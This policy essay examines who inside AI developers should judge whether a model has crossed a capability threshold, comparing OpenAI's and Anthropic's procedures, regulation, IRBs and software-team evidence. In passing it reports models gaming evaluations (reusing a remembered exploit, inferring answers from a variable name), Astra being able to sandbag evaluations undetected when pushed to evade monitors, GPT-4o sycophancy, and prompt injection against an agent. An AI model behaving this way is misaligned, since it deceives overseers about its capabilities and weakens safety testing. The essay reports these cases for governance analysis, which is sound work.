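# Who inside an AI developer should decide whether a capability threshold has been crossed

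## What a threshold decision is and who makes it today

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety policies promising stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. Someone inside the company then has to judge whether a particular model has reached that level. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one such level, roughly the ability to take over the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) also conceded that ruling the level out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

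A company has to choose who makes a subjective assessment. It can assign the assessment to a central review body, a standing group separate from the team that built the model. It can leave the decision, or a decisive part of it, to the many engineers and researchers who work with the model (distributed judgment). Or it can name one executive to decide and hold that person accountable for the result. The large developers' published procedures combine these approaches in different proportions.

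### Threshold decisions and deployment decisions

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in a model that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three risk areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards ready before release. At Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and its guideline is to halt further development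 until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

The threshold decision is a judgment about whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The company can conclude that it has, that it has not, or that nobody can rule it out. The deployment decision is a separate judgment about whether the company may release or use the model, given its capabilities and safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, OpenAI found that its Astra model had reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold, then separately found that the safeguards were good enough for release.

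Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is separate from deciding whether to release it, and different people may be suited to each decision. Security engineers may be the best people to judge whether a model can break out of a hardened browser, since that is a question of fact. Deciding whether to release that model anyway involves weighing risks and benefits, and a company might reasonably want its chief executive to be responsible for that decision.

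Threshold decisions can also be wrong in two ways, which harm different people. In a missed crossing, the company decides that a model has not reached a threshold when it has. The dangerous model then gets only ordinary protections, and most of the people at risk are outside the company. In a false alarm, the company decides that a model has reached a threshold when it has not. Much of the harm then falls on the company itself, through delay, safeguards that get in the way of legitimate customers and, at the Critical level, perhaps a stop to training. Most of the people a false alarm would hurt are therefore at the company when it makes the decision, unlike most of the people a missed crossing would endanger. Much of the argument about who should decide is about this difference.

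### Why test scores do not settle the matter

If a test could show clearly whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, it would hardly matter who decided, because an engineer could run the test and report the result. Anthropic's early policy came closer to this by specifying tests in advance. In October 2024, the company replaced them with a written argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve them in advance.

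Models also become too capable for their tests to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tried. The benchmark measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. A perfect score shows that the model can do at least this much, but not how much more it can do. The score may also somewhat overstate Astra's ability, because the flaws were historical and some had probably appeared in its training data. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that instead. OpenAI responded by building a new test set from vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and by adding trials in which human experts watched the model attack real software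 without giving it any ideas. It had already dropped two tests for the lower, High threshold because recent models had saturated them.

When a model can still score higher on a test, someone has to choose the score that counts as a warning. OpenAI called this choice difficult for its three new biology tests. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for one test it also used an empirical baseline. Astra scored 0.40 on predicting how mutations change a protein's function, against a warning level of 0.60. Its best score on predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells was 0.45, against a level of 0.75. These margins are comfortable only if the staff and the experts they consulted set the levels roughly right. OpenAI also retired an older biology test, partly because some interim versions of the model had used the name of a variable in the test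 environment to infer how many correct answers each question had.

Evidence from outside testers can be mixed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra before release. The model scored 57.8% on one test, the highest result SecureBio had recorded on it, but 61.6% on another, below its predecessor's 67.6%. Neither company's policy has a formula for deciding from such results whether a threshold has been crossed.

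A low score can mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Elicitation, the work of drawing out the most a model can do, is easy to do badly. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having substantially understated the model's abilities was low. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model might also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected. This does not show that Astra underperforms without instruction, but it makes a low score harder to trust.

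Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed can also require interpreting its wording. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July, after internal discussion raised the case in which overall progress is steady or slowing but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic decided that a model would not cross the threshold in that case, and added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". No benchmark could have settled the question, because it was about what the company had meant by the threshold.

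For these reasons, OpenAI describes the threshold decision as a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, with scores as one input. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for regulators, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out a crossing, even without direct evidence of one. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a provisional finding of this kind about Astra. This rule of thumb puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold, but somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough to show that.

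### OpenAI: a committee advises and the chief executive decides

OpenAI's procedure starts with automated tests, which staff run on every covered model before deployment. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI picked in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations relevant to interpreting them. OpenAI does not name the team that writes the report.

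The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can determine that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend the matching safeguards. It can conclude that the model has not crossed it, an option OpenAI describes for cases where the automated scores stayed below their indicative thresholds. Or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. The group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and it reviews a later report on safeguards.

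The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes all final decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee can observe the process, review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

Appendix B of the framework, where OpenAI lists these powers, clearly shows that leadership holds more power than the Safety Advisory Group. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and appoints its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, since the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group is therefore a central body for reviewing evidence, but its power is only advisory.

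OpenAI should be clearer about whether its chief executive can overrule the committee's finding on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In the section on capability, the committee determines whether a model has crossed one. In Appendix B, the chief executive makes *all* final decisions, but OpenAI's only examples are accepting leftover risk and approving release, which are part of the deployment decision. The natural reading is that the chief executive could overrule a finding on capability too. OpenAI could have added a sentence ruling this out, to protect the threshold decision from commercial pressure.

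This text dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has said that it will change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, called for a broader approach that builds on the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. It is also disputed whether the preparedness team, which supports the committee, still exists. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains. The dispute matters because a committee that works from a written report depends heavily on whoever prepares it.

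### Anthropic: two executives decide and the board hears afterwards

Anthropic gives the decision to two named office-holders. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 8, 2026, organises the judgment around a Risk Report published every three to six months. The report covers all publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those covered in earlier reports. It must discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds.

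Anthropic's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then comment on it, checking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of the board.

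If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report, rather than only being told afterwards. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other companies' models already impose so much. The argument may be correct, but it is also the one a company in a race will find most tempting, which is presumably why Anthropic does not leave the decision to the two executives. OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment when a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Its conditions include a public acknowledgement but not the board's approval.

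The five steps apply to Risk Reports, but Anthropic releases models more often than it publishes those reports. When it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. The policy sets out no separate drafting, comment and approval steps for these analyses. The closest provision is the Responsible Scaling Officer's general duty to approve development and deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments. The same officer makes the judgment calls on what the policy means, so much may depend on one person between reports.

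Several provisions give other people a chance to object. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct must go to at least one board member. The Trust can request an outside review, and it approves the reviewers.

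The threshold decision at Anthropic matters less than it used to. Since version 3.0, of February 2026, the policy has separated what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The most demanding safeguards are in the second group, so crossing a threshold alone no longer commits Anthropic to them. But a model over the automated-research threshold counts as "highly capable", and a Risk Report covering such a model must go to an outside reviewer if the public version has significant redactions. If Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would have to delay until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained.

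### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind relies on standing corporate councils. Its Frontier Safety Framework calls capability thresholds "critical capability levels". Staff run early-warning evaluations with alerts meant to go off before a model reaches one of these levels, and an alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. The February 2025 version gave examples of bodies that would review and approve such a plan: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The wording ("such as", "and/or") left open which council would act in a given case. Google has since revised the framework.

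Meta and Microsoft published frameworks in February 2025 that give senior management the final decision. At Meta, research and product teams and a multidisciplinary group of reviewers examine the assessment, and a leadership team then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. At Microsoft, the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, receive a recommendation and make the decision.

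| Developer | Who drafts the evidence | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can block or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff (no team named) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | The board can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic | Internal subject-matter experts | Other staff, usually some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case leans on competitors' risks |
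| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Evaluation staff | Internal and outside experts as needed | One or more corporate councils | No further body named |

Under these written procedures, the engineers who work with a model supply evidence and comments but have no vote. Anthropic comes closest to giving them one, since its experts write the first draft, which goes to the executives and then the board along with their colleagues' criticisms. At OpenAI, an employee can request a summary of the test results and the committee's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. Distributed judgment, in which the engineers would have a decisive say, is so far only a proposal.

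### What the law requires

Two sets of rules affect how a company divides this responsibility, but neither specifies who must make the decision. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance ensures that this happens. A company could comply by giving the decision to a committee, a single executive or a vote of the engineering staff, as long as it wrote the arrangement down and followed it.

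The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about roles. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to assigning clear responsibility, at every level of the organisation, for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that management, and providing assurance that it works. They also commit to giving the people in those roles adequate resources. Banks ordinarily structure risk management this way, separating the people who run a risk from the people who check them. The Code encourages some separation of this kind, but it does not require companies to give the checkers the final decision.

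OpenAI's response to both sets of rules shows how much discretion they leave to developers. OpenAI assigns compliance with the Californian act to its US operating company and compliance with the EU code to OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. For details of who decides about deployment, its regulatory document refers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as the foundation of its approach when it announced the regulatory document. Two companies therefore hold the legal duty, but the chief executive still makes the decision. The regulatory document also sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does. Its bar is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. But in cybersecurity,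 its top risk tier repeats the framework's definition of the Critical threshold almost word for word, so a single finding about a model would apply to both.

### Institutional review boards as a comparison

AI developers have made threshold decisions for only a few years and have published little about their deliberations. Medicine and the social sciences have a much longer record of committees that decide whether risky work may go ahead. In the United States these committees are called institutional review boards, or IRBs, and they must approve most research on human subjects before it starts. The United Kingdom and many other countries have comparable bodies called research ethics committees.

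The American system of research review grew out of a scandal. In 1972 the press revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men in and around Tuskegee, Alabama. The researchers misled the men about their condition and kept them from treatment even after penicillin had become the standard cure. Some federal funders already required a form of committee review, but Congress wrote this into law with the National Research Act of 1974. Detailed regulations followed, and their core, the Common Rule, now binds most federal agencies that fund research. The system rests on the idea that investigators who want their study to happen are poor judges of whether it should, and this applies to AI developers with little change.

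An IRB has at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must be a scientist, at least one a non-scientist, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may not take part in its review, except to provide information. The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and it can suspend a running study if unexpected serious harm emerges. It checks, among other things, whether the researchers have minimised the risks to participants, whether the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, and whether participants will give informed consent. Officials of the institution cannot overturn a refusal, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no power to make a final refusal.

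The comparison is useful because an IRB, like the committees inside AI companies, is usually part of the organisation whose work it judges. Its members are often colleagues of the applicants, and the institution has money and reputation at stake. Because the United States has more than two thousand IRBs, researchers have sent the same study to many of them to compare the answers, timed the reviews, and observed what applicants do to get approved. Researchers can't do this with AI developers, because each has one decision procedure and makes only a few decisions a year.

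The comparison with IRBs has limits. An IRB reads a protocol that states what the investigators intend to do and to whom, so it knows what it is being asked to allow, though it may misjudge the risks. A threshold decision concerns a model whose abilities are uncertain, and a committee can follow its procedure perfectly and still be wrong because a test missed something. Because an IRB weighs risk against benefit, its work looks more like a deployment decision than a threshold decision. Evidence about how IRBs handle values will therefore apply to threshold decisions less well than evidence about how they handle workload, expertise and pressure.

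The two kinds of committee also look for different harms. An IRB protects the people enrolled in a study, and under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the research's findings. AI capability thresholds exist almost entirely because of such effects on people who never agreed to take part.

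## The case for a central review body

The people who build a model often run the tests for dangerous abilities during its training. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that this invites error, because researchers and engineers want to develop and deploy quickly and may downplay worrying results, "consciously or not". The temptation is stronger when crossing a threshold could stop a training run, because everyone whose work depends on the run then has a reason to conclude that the model is still below it.

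This can happen even when everyone is honest. The evidence is usually ambiguous, so an engineer who has spent a year on a model can attribute a high score to luck or leaked test questions, and may be right. Supporters of a central review body want the decision made by someone who did not build the model and will not lose a year's work if it is found to have crossed the threshold.

### Separating the judges from the builders

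Most listed companies, especially banks, manage this conflict with the Three Lines Model, which *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applied to AI. Business managers run the company's activities and are responsible for the risks. Risk and compliance specialists help the managers, monitor them and challenge them. Internal auditors are independent of both groups and tell the board whether the company's risk management works.

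Schuett wants AI developers to have internal auditors of this kind. They could sit in on discussions of test results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also ask which dangerous abilities the company had never tested for, and check through interviews and documents whether staff follow the safety framework in practice or only formally. An internal auditor would tell the board whether the method behind a threshold decision was sound, but would not make the decision. The argument from internal audit therefore supports an independent check on whoever decides, whether that is a committee, an executive or the engineers.

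Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, consider a body with more power. It could review model releases much as an institutional review board reviews studies, but it would consider safety in general, not only the safety of research subjects. It could assess a model's risks itself, check an existing assessment or commission one from outside. A strong version could delay or veto a release.

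Such a board has to balance access to information against independence. A board of employees finds things out more easily, because its members know the company and the people in it. But management can disband it, its members have little protection if they annoy their superiors, and nobody can legally enforce its decisions. A board outside the company can bind it by contract, although few companies are likely to agree to that. In 2023, the only such board with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content moderation. Axon, the maker of Tasers, had a board that could only advise and that the company was free not to consult. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned after Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without asking them.

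Schuett and colleagues suggest protecting a board by letting it choose its future members and by forbidding the company to remove members over a substantive decision. By contrast, OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group.

The voting rule also matters, because a board that needs a large majority to act will tend not to act. If two-thirds of the members must agree that a model has crossed the threshold, a split committee errs by missing a crossing. If two-thirds must agree to clear the model, it errs by raising a false alarm. The second rule is safer for people outside the company, who have no vote.

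### One standard and a written record

When the wording of a threshold is unclear, as Anthropic's was for automated research, a standing body can decide once what it means, record its reasons and apply the same interpretation to the next model. Separate product teams might interpret the threshold differently, and each would be tempted to choose the reading that let its own model through.

The written reasons would also let a director see later, for example, that the committee accepted a narrow margin in March, and ask why it accepted a narrower one in September. But committees do not automatically keep useful records. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one participant pointed out that the United States has no national database of studies that IRBs rejected as abusive, and knew of no individual IRB that tried to track them. An AI company that wanted precedents would have to require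 written reasons from the start.

A committee's standard can also drift without anyone deciding to change it. The psychologist David Levari and colleagues asked volunteers to act as institutional review board members. According to Good Science Project's *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*, as clearly unethical proposals became rarer, the volunteers started rejecting ambiguous ones they would have approved before. The volunteers were not trained reviewers, and AI committees face the opposite trend, since dangerous abilities are becoming more common. If the effect also works in reverse, a committee that sees alarming results every month may come to find them ordinary. Precedents would at least make this drift easier to notice.

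### A view across teams, and someone to question

Companies often split risk management among legal, security, compliance and other teams, which can duplicate work and leave gaps. A central body that reviews every model can notice that several teams have skipped the same test, or that one team's surprising result has started to appear elsewhere.

A central review body also helps the board of directors, which cannot oversee a threshold decision without reliable information from inside the company. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they seem to want to hear. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, its members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett is careful about this example because many details were not public and nobody can say whether internal auditors would have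 changed the outcome.

A central review body gives directors, regulators and outside auditors one group to question and one file to read. If the engineers decided collectively, a regulator who wanted to know why the company had cleared a model might have to interview dozens of them. With a central body, employees would also know where to take a concern. Schuett imagines, for example, an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who threatens to fire the engineer for saying so.

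*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) addresses practical questions such as how much technical information auditors need, how to keep them independent without endangering the company's secrets, and how often they can audit without slowing everyone down. Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction and that senior management can capture the audit function. Schuett and colleagues also warn that when there is a review board, other teams may check their own work less carefully because they expect the board to catch mistakes, even if it has time only for a quick sanity check.

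### How the developers' frameworks score

Few developers have promised structures like these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, if the framework does not mention the practice, to 100%, if it meets the criterion to the highest standard. The median score for risk governance was 20%, but a company that copied the best provision from each of its rivals would have scored 75%.

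| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance overall | 49% | 35% | 12% | Anthropic, 49% |
| Named risk owners | 50% | 25% or less | 25% or less | Microsoft, 75% |
| Management-level risk committee | 0% | 0% | 0% | G42, 90% |
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | 75% | 75% | 50% or more | Six companies, 75% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | Microsoft, 50% |
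| Board-level risk oversight | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | OpenAI and Naver, 90% |

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their rules on whether to go ahead with a model. Only G42, an Emirati company, clearly described a committee of managers responsible for risk, and the assessors' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework. OpenAI scored zero on this criterion, but Stelling and colleagues counted its Safety Advisory Group under a separate heading, advisory committees, where OpenAI scored 90%. Most developers, then, have written down how they will decide, but very few have given the decision to a committee.

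The scores are based only on companies' documents, so a careful company with a vague framework will score badly, and a company may break the promises it is scored on. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, after committing to share such results. A company also gets credit for having a process, whether or not the process is any good. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

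The scores provide little evidence on whether a committee is better than its alternatives. The criteria come from industries that use risk officers, committees and auditors, so a company scores well by resembling those industries, and the exercise doesn't test whether the resemblance leads to better decisions. Anthropic ranked first on governance despite having no risk committee, partly because it scored 75% for having a Responsible Scaling Officer.

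### Two review bodies at work

Microsoft has a central team that reviews what it calls sensitive uses of AI. Staff must submit a project if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them in the year to June 2026.

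One recent case was Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings for its user. The central review team and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, identified the main risks, including hidden instructions in outside content that could hijack the agent. The reviewers thus helped decide what to test, and the developers, who knew the product, ran the evaluations. The developers also added safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent sends anything the user has not already authorised.

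Microsoft's reviewers also see work from across teams, as supporters of a central body promise. More than 30% of the past year's cases involved agents or similar autonomy, and since 2025 a related programme has offered guidance on new abilities, such as long-term memory, before formal policy covers them. But the review totals don't show how many products reviewers stopped or changed. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that Microsoft claimed to have declined to build and deploy some AI applications.

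Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which covers the harms to society that IRBs leave out, has published more about its effects. Researchers who apply for certain AI grants must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from fields as varied as medicine, computer science and history then responds, and the university releases the money only when the process is complete. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) reports that the panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Afterwards, 58% of the researchers who responded said that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to submit again. In Stanford's *Q&A*, Bernstein, one of the founders, describes being surprised by this, having expected complaints about red tape. However, the respondents were judging their own projects and might need the panel's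 approval again.

The panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals by November 2024, according to the university's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2024). In one of them, a team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While working through the examples on the review form, the researchers realised that someone could use the tool to develop toxic chemicals. The panel pressed them for stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. The panel then developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine, which became guidance for later cases.

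### Are review boards worth having?

Carl Schneider, a professor of law and internal medicine at the University of Michigan, would abolish institutional review boards (IRBs). In an interview with Inside Higher Ed about his book *The Censor's Hand*, he argued that dealing with IRBs can consume 15% of the budget of a study at several sites, and that there is no good evidence that they improve research or protect its subjects. IRBs also have a reason to be too strict, since they risk blame if they approve a study that goes wrong but suffer little if they reject a good one. Schneider would rather punish researchers who do harm, as the law punishes doctors and journalists, than require all researchers to get permission first.

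Defenders reply that the benefits of review are hard to see because, as Pacific Standard's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards* points out, nobody can count the disasters that did not happen. Schneider assumes that researchers already design their studies to minimise risk, but they may do so because they know that an IRB will read the proposal. If so, a board could approve nearly everything and still reduce risk, because researchers drop the worst ideas and repair the others before applying. The Stanford chemists' experience fits this account, since they found the danger in their own project before the panel reviewed it.

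For this reason, approval figures cannot settle the dispute, but that does not show that review boards work. Researchers have mostly studied other questions about them. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, complained that audits look at structure and process, which cannot show whether participants are safer. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found that the largest group of studies, 53%, assessed the committees' structures and protocols. Surveys measure only people's opinions of review. In *Perspectives of Singaporean biomedical researchers and research support staff*, most respondents thought IRB review had a positive effect overall, but a sizeable share thought it had none.

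Schneider's case is weaker against AI committees than against IRBs. He argues that most research poses no greater risk than people handle every day without supervision, which may be true of questionnaires but not of a model that could help to kill thousands of people. Punishment after the fact would come too late for the victims, and no company could compensate for the harm. The incentives also differ, because a false alarm hurts the colleagues of an AI company's committee, making it more likely to be too lenient than too strict. His complaint about expertise is harder to dismiss, since no committee can master biology, cybersecurity and machine learning as well as the specialists who run the tests.

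### What the position depends on

A central review body is the right choice only if self-interest distorts threshold decisions more than unfamiliarity with the model does, because a committee has less stake in the result but also knows the model less well. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the typical mistake is a builder explaining away a bad result. But if the typical mistake is a test that nobody knew how to run properly, a committee of outsiders will miss it too, and may be more confident in the result than the builders were.

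The committee would also have to see the raw evidence, including results the builders would rather leave out. It would have to judge similar evidence consistently, which IRBs often fail to do. Its conclusions would have to be hard for executives to ignore. And its reviews would have to be quick and useful enough that teams brought it their doubts early instead of learning how to get past it.

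## The case for the judgment of the engineers who work with the model

A central review body learns about a model mostly from documents that engineers write for it. Those engineers choose which results to include, which odd runs to describe and how much effort to put into each test. If they already know what is needed to settle the question, the company loses some of that knowledge by passing the decision to people who can only read about the model.

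Few people argue that the engineers should decide with nobody above them, though Elon Musk has come close. After a wave of departures from his company xAI, Musk wrote that "everyone's job is safety" and, according to CryptoRank's *Musk fires back*, dismissed separate safety departments as often "fake", set up to reassure outsiders. But one former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", as reported in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Musk's slogan also leaves out the important question of whether engineers can stop a release, since a company can abolish its safety department without giving them that power.

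The position usually appears as a claim that the engineers who work with the model have the decisive knowledge. People who accept that claim tend to draw modest conclusions from it, for instance that safety specialists should work inside the teams that train models.

### What engineers know that a report leaves out

Engineers see how a model got its answer, which a score doesn't show. Astra swapped in a flaw it remembered, and interim versions took a hint from a variable's name. To find this out, someone had to look at what the model had done and recognise that it was strange.

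The engineers also know how much effort went into a test. A score of 45% after a single afternoon is weaker evidence of the model's limit than the same score after a month of trying different tools and prompts. A report can list the techniques the testers used, but the engineer who ran the test also knows which promising ideas there was no time to try and whether the score was still climbing when work stopped. That knowledge matters a great deal when the company decides whether it can rule out a crossing.

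Engineers can also act within hours on what they see. They can rerun a suspicious test or restrict access to a model while a committee is still waiting for a report.

Hundreds of engineers who use the model daily are also harder to mislead than one committee, because each engineer has their own evidence, while an omission in the committee's file can mislead every member at once. This could help even against a model that deliberately underperforms on tests, since it would have to hide the same ability during ordinary work. But the protection depends on what engineers use the model for. They would probably notice a jump in research ability, because they use models to write code and run experiments all day, but they don't ordinarily ask for help with growing a pathogen.

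An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, shows what can happen when a company discounts this kind of knowledge. Before the launch in April 2025, automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update, then soon withdrew it because it was sycophantic (it flattered users and agreed with them too readily). In *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI admitted that launching had been "the wrong call" and that it had no deployment test for sycophancy. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests over the testers' impressions.

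The testers noticed a problem that no test covered, and they could notice dangerous abilities in the same way. But this was a decision about whether to deploy a model with an unpleasant personality, and it became well known because the testers were right. OpenAI has not published how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine, so nobody can say how much weight such a feeling deserves.

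### Evidence from software teams

Software companies have long argued about who should approve a change to a running system. Many use a change advisory board, a committee that reviews changes before engineers deploy them. The main alternative is peer review, in which another engineer on the team checks the change. The best outside evidence for trusting engineers comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme that surveys people who build and run software.

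Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported the early results in their book *Accelerate* (2018). They compared four arrangements: outside approval for every change, outside approval for high-risk changes only, peer review, and no approval process. *Management Practices for Software*, a set of notes on the book, reports that outside approval for every change was associated with worse performance, while outside approval for high-risk changes only had no significant correlation with performance. According to Plushcap's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, the boards were associated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, and did not reduce the failure rate.

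DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* surveyed almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers, about half of them in North America. It sorted teams into four groups by speed and stability, and the best group did much better than the worst.

| Measure | Elite performers | Low performers |
|---|---|---|
| How often they release changes | Several times a day | Once a month to once every six months |
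| Time from committing code to running it in production | Less than a day | One to six months |
| Time to restore service after a failure | Less than an hour | One week to one month |
| Share of changes that fail and need a fix | 0–15% | 46–60% |

Respondents to DORA's survey were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It also tested an explanation for why approval might make things worse, and the survey data supported it. Each extra approval slows the process, so teams save up changes and release them in larger batches, which do more damage when something breaks.

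Some of the trouble may come from confusion about the approval process rather than from the boards themselves. Respondents whose teams clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. An AI company that keeps its committee could therefore still gain by telling engineers what the committee needs and how long its review will take.

DORA accepts that someone other than the engineer who wrote a change must approve it, but argues that a colleague can do this. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that board members far from a change may not understand its implications, though it also advises teams to flag high-risk changes early for additional scrutiny. Practitioners would make the technical judgments, while senior people on boards would weigh time to market against business risk. An AI developer could similarly separate its threshold decisions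 from its deployment decisions.

### How far the software evidence carries over

The studies rely on respondents' accounts of their own organisations, and the correlations are especially hard to interpret. DORA notes that companies often add approvals after a run of failures, so poor performance may lead companies to create approval boards, as well as result from them. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees also performed worse, which DORA attributes to both heavy procedures and tightly coupled systems, in which a change to one part easily breaks another. A survey can't easily separate the effects of the procedures from those of the systems.

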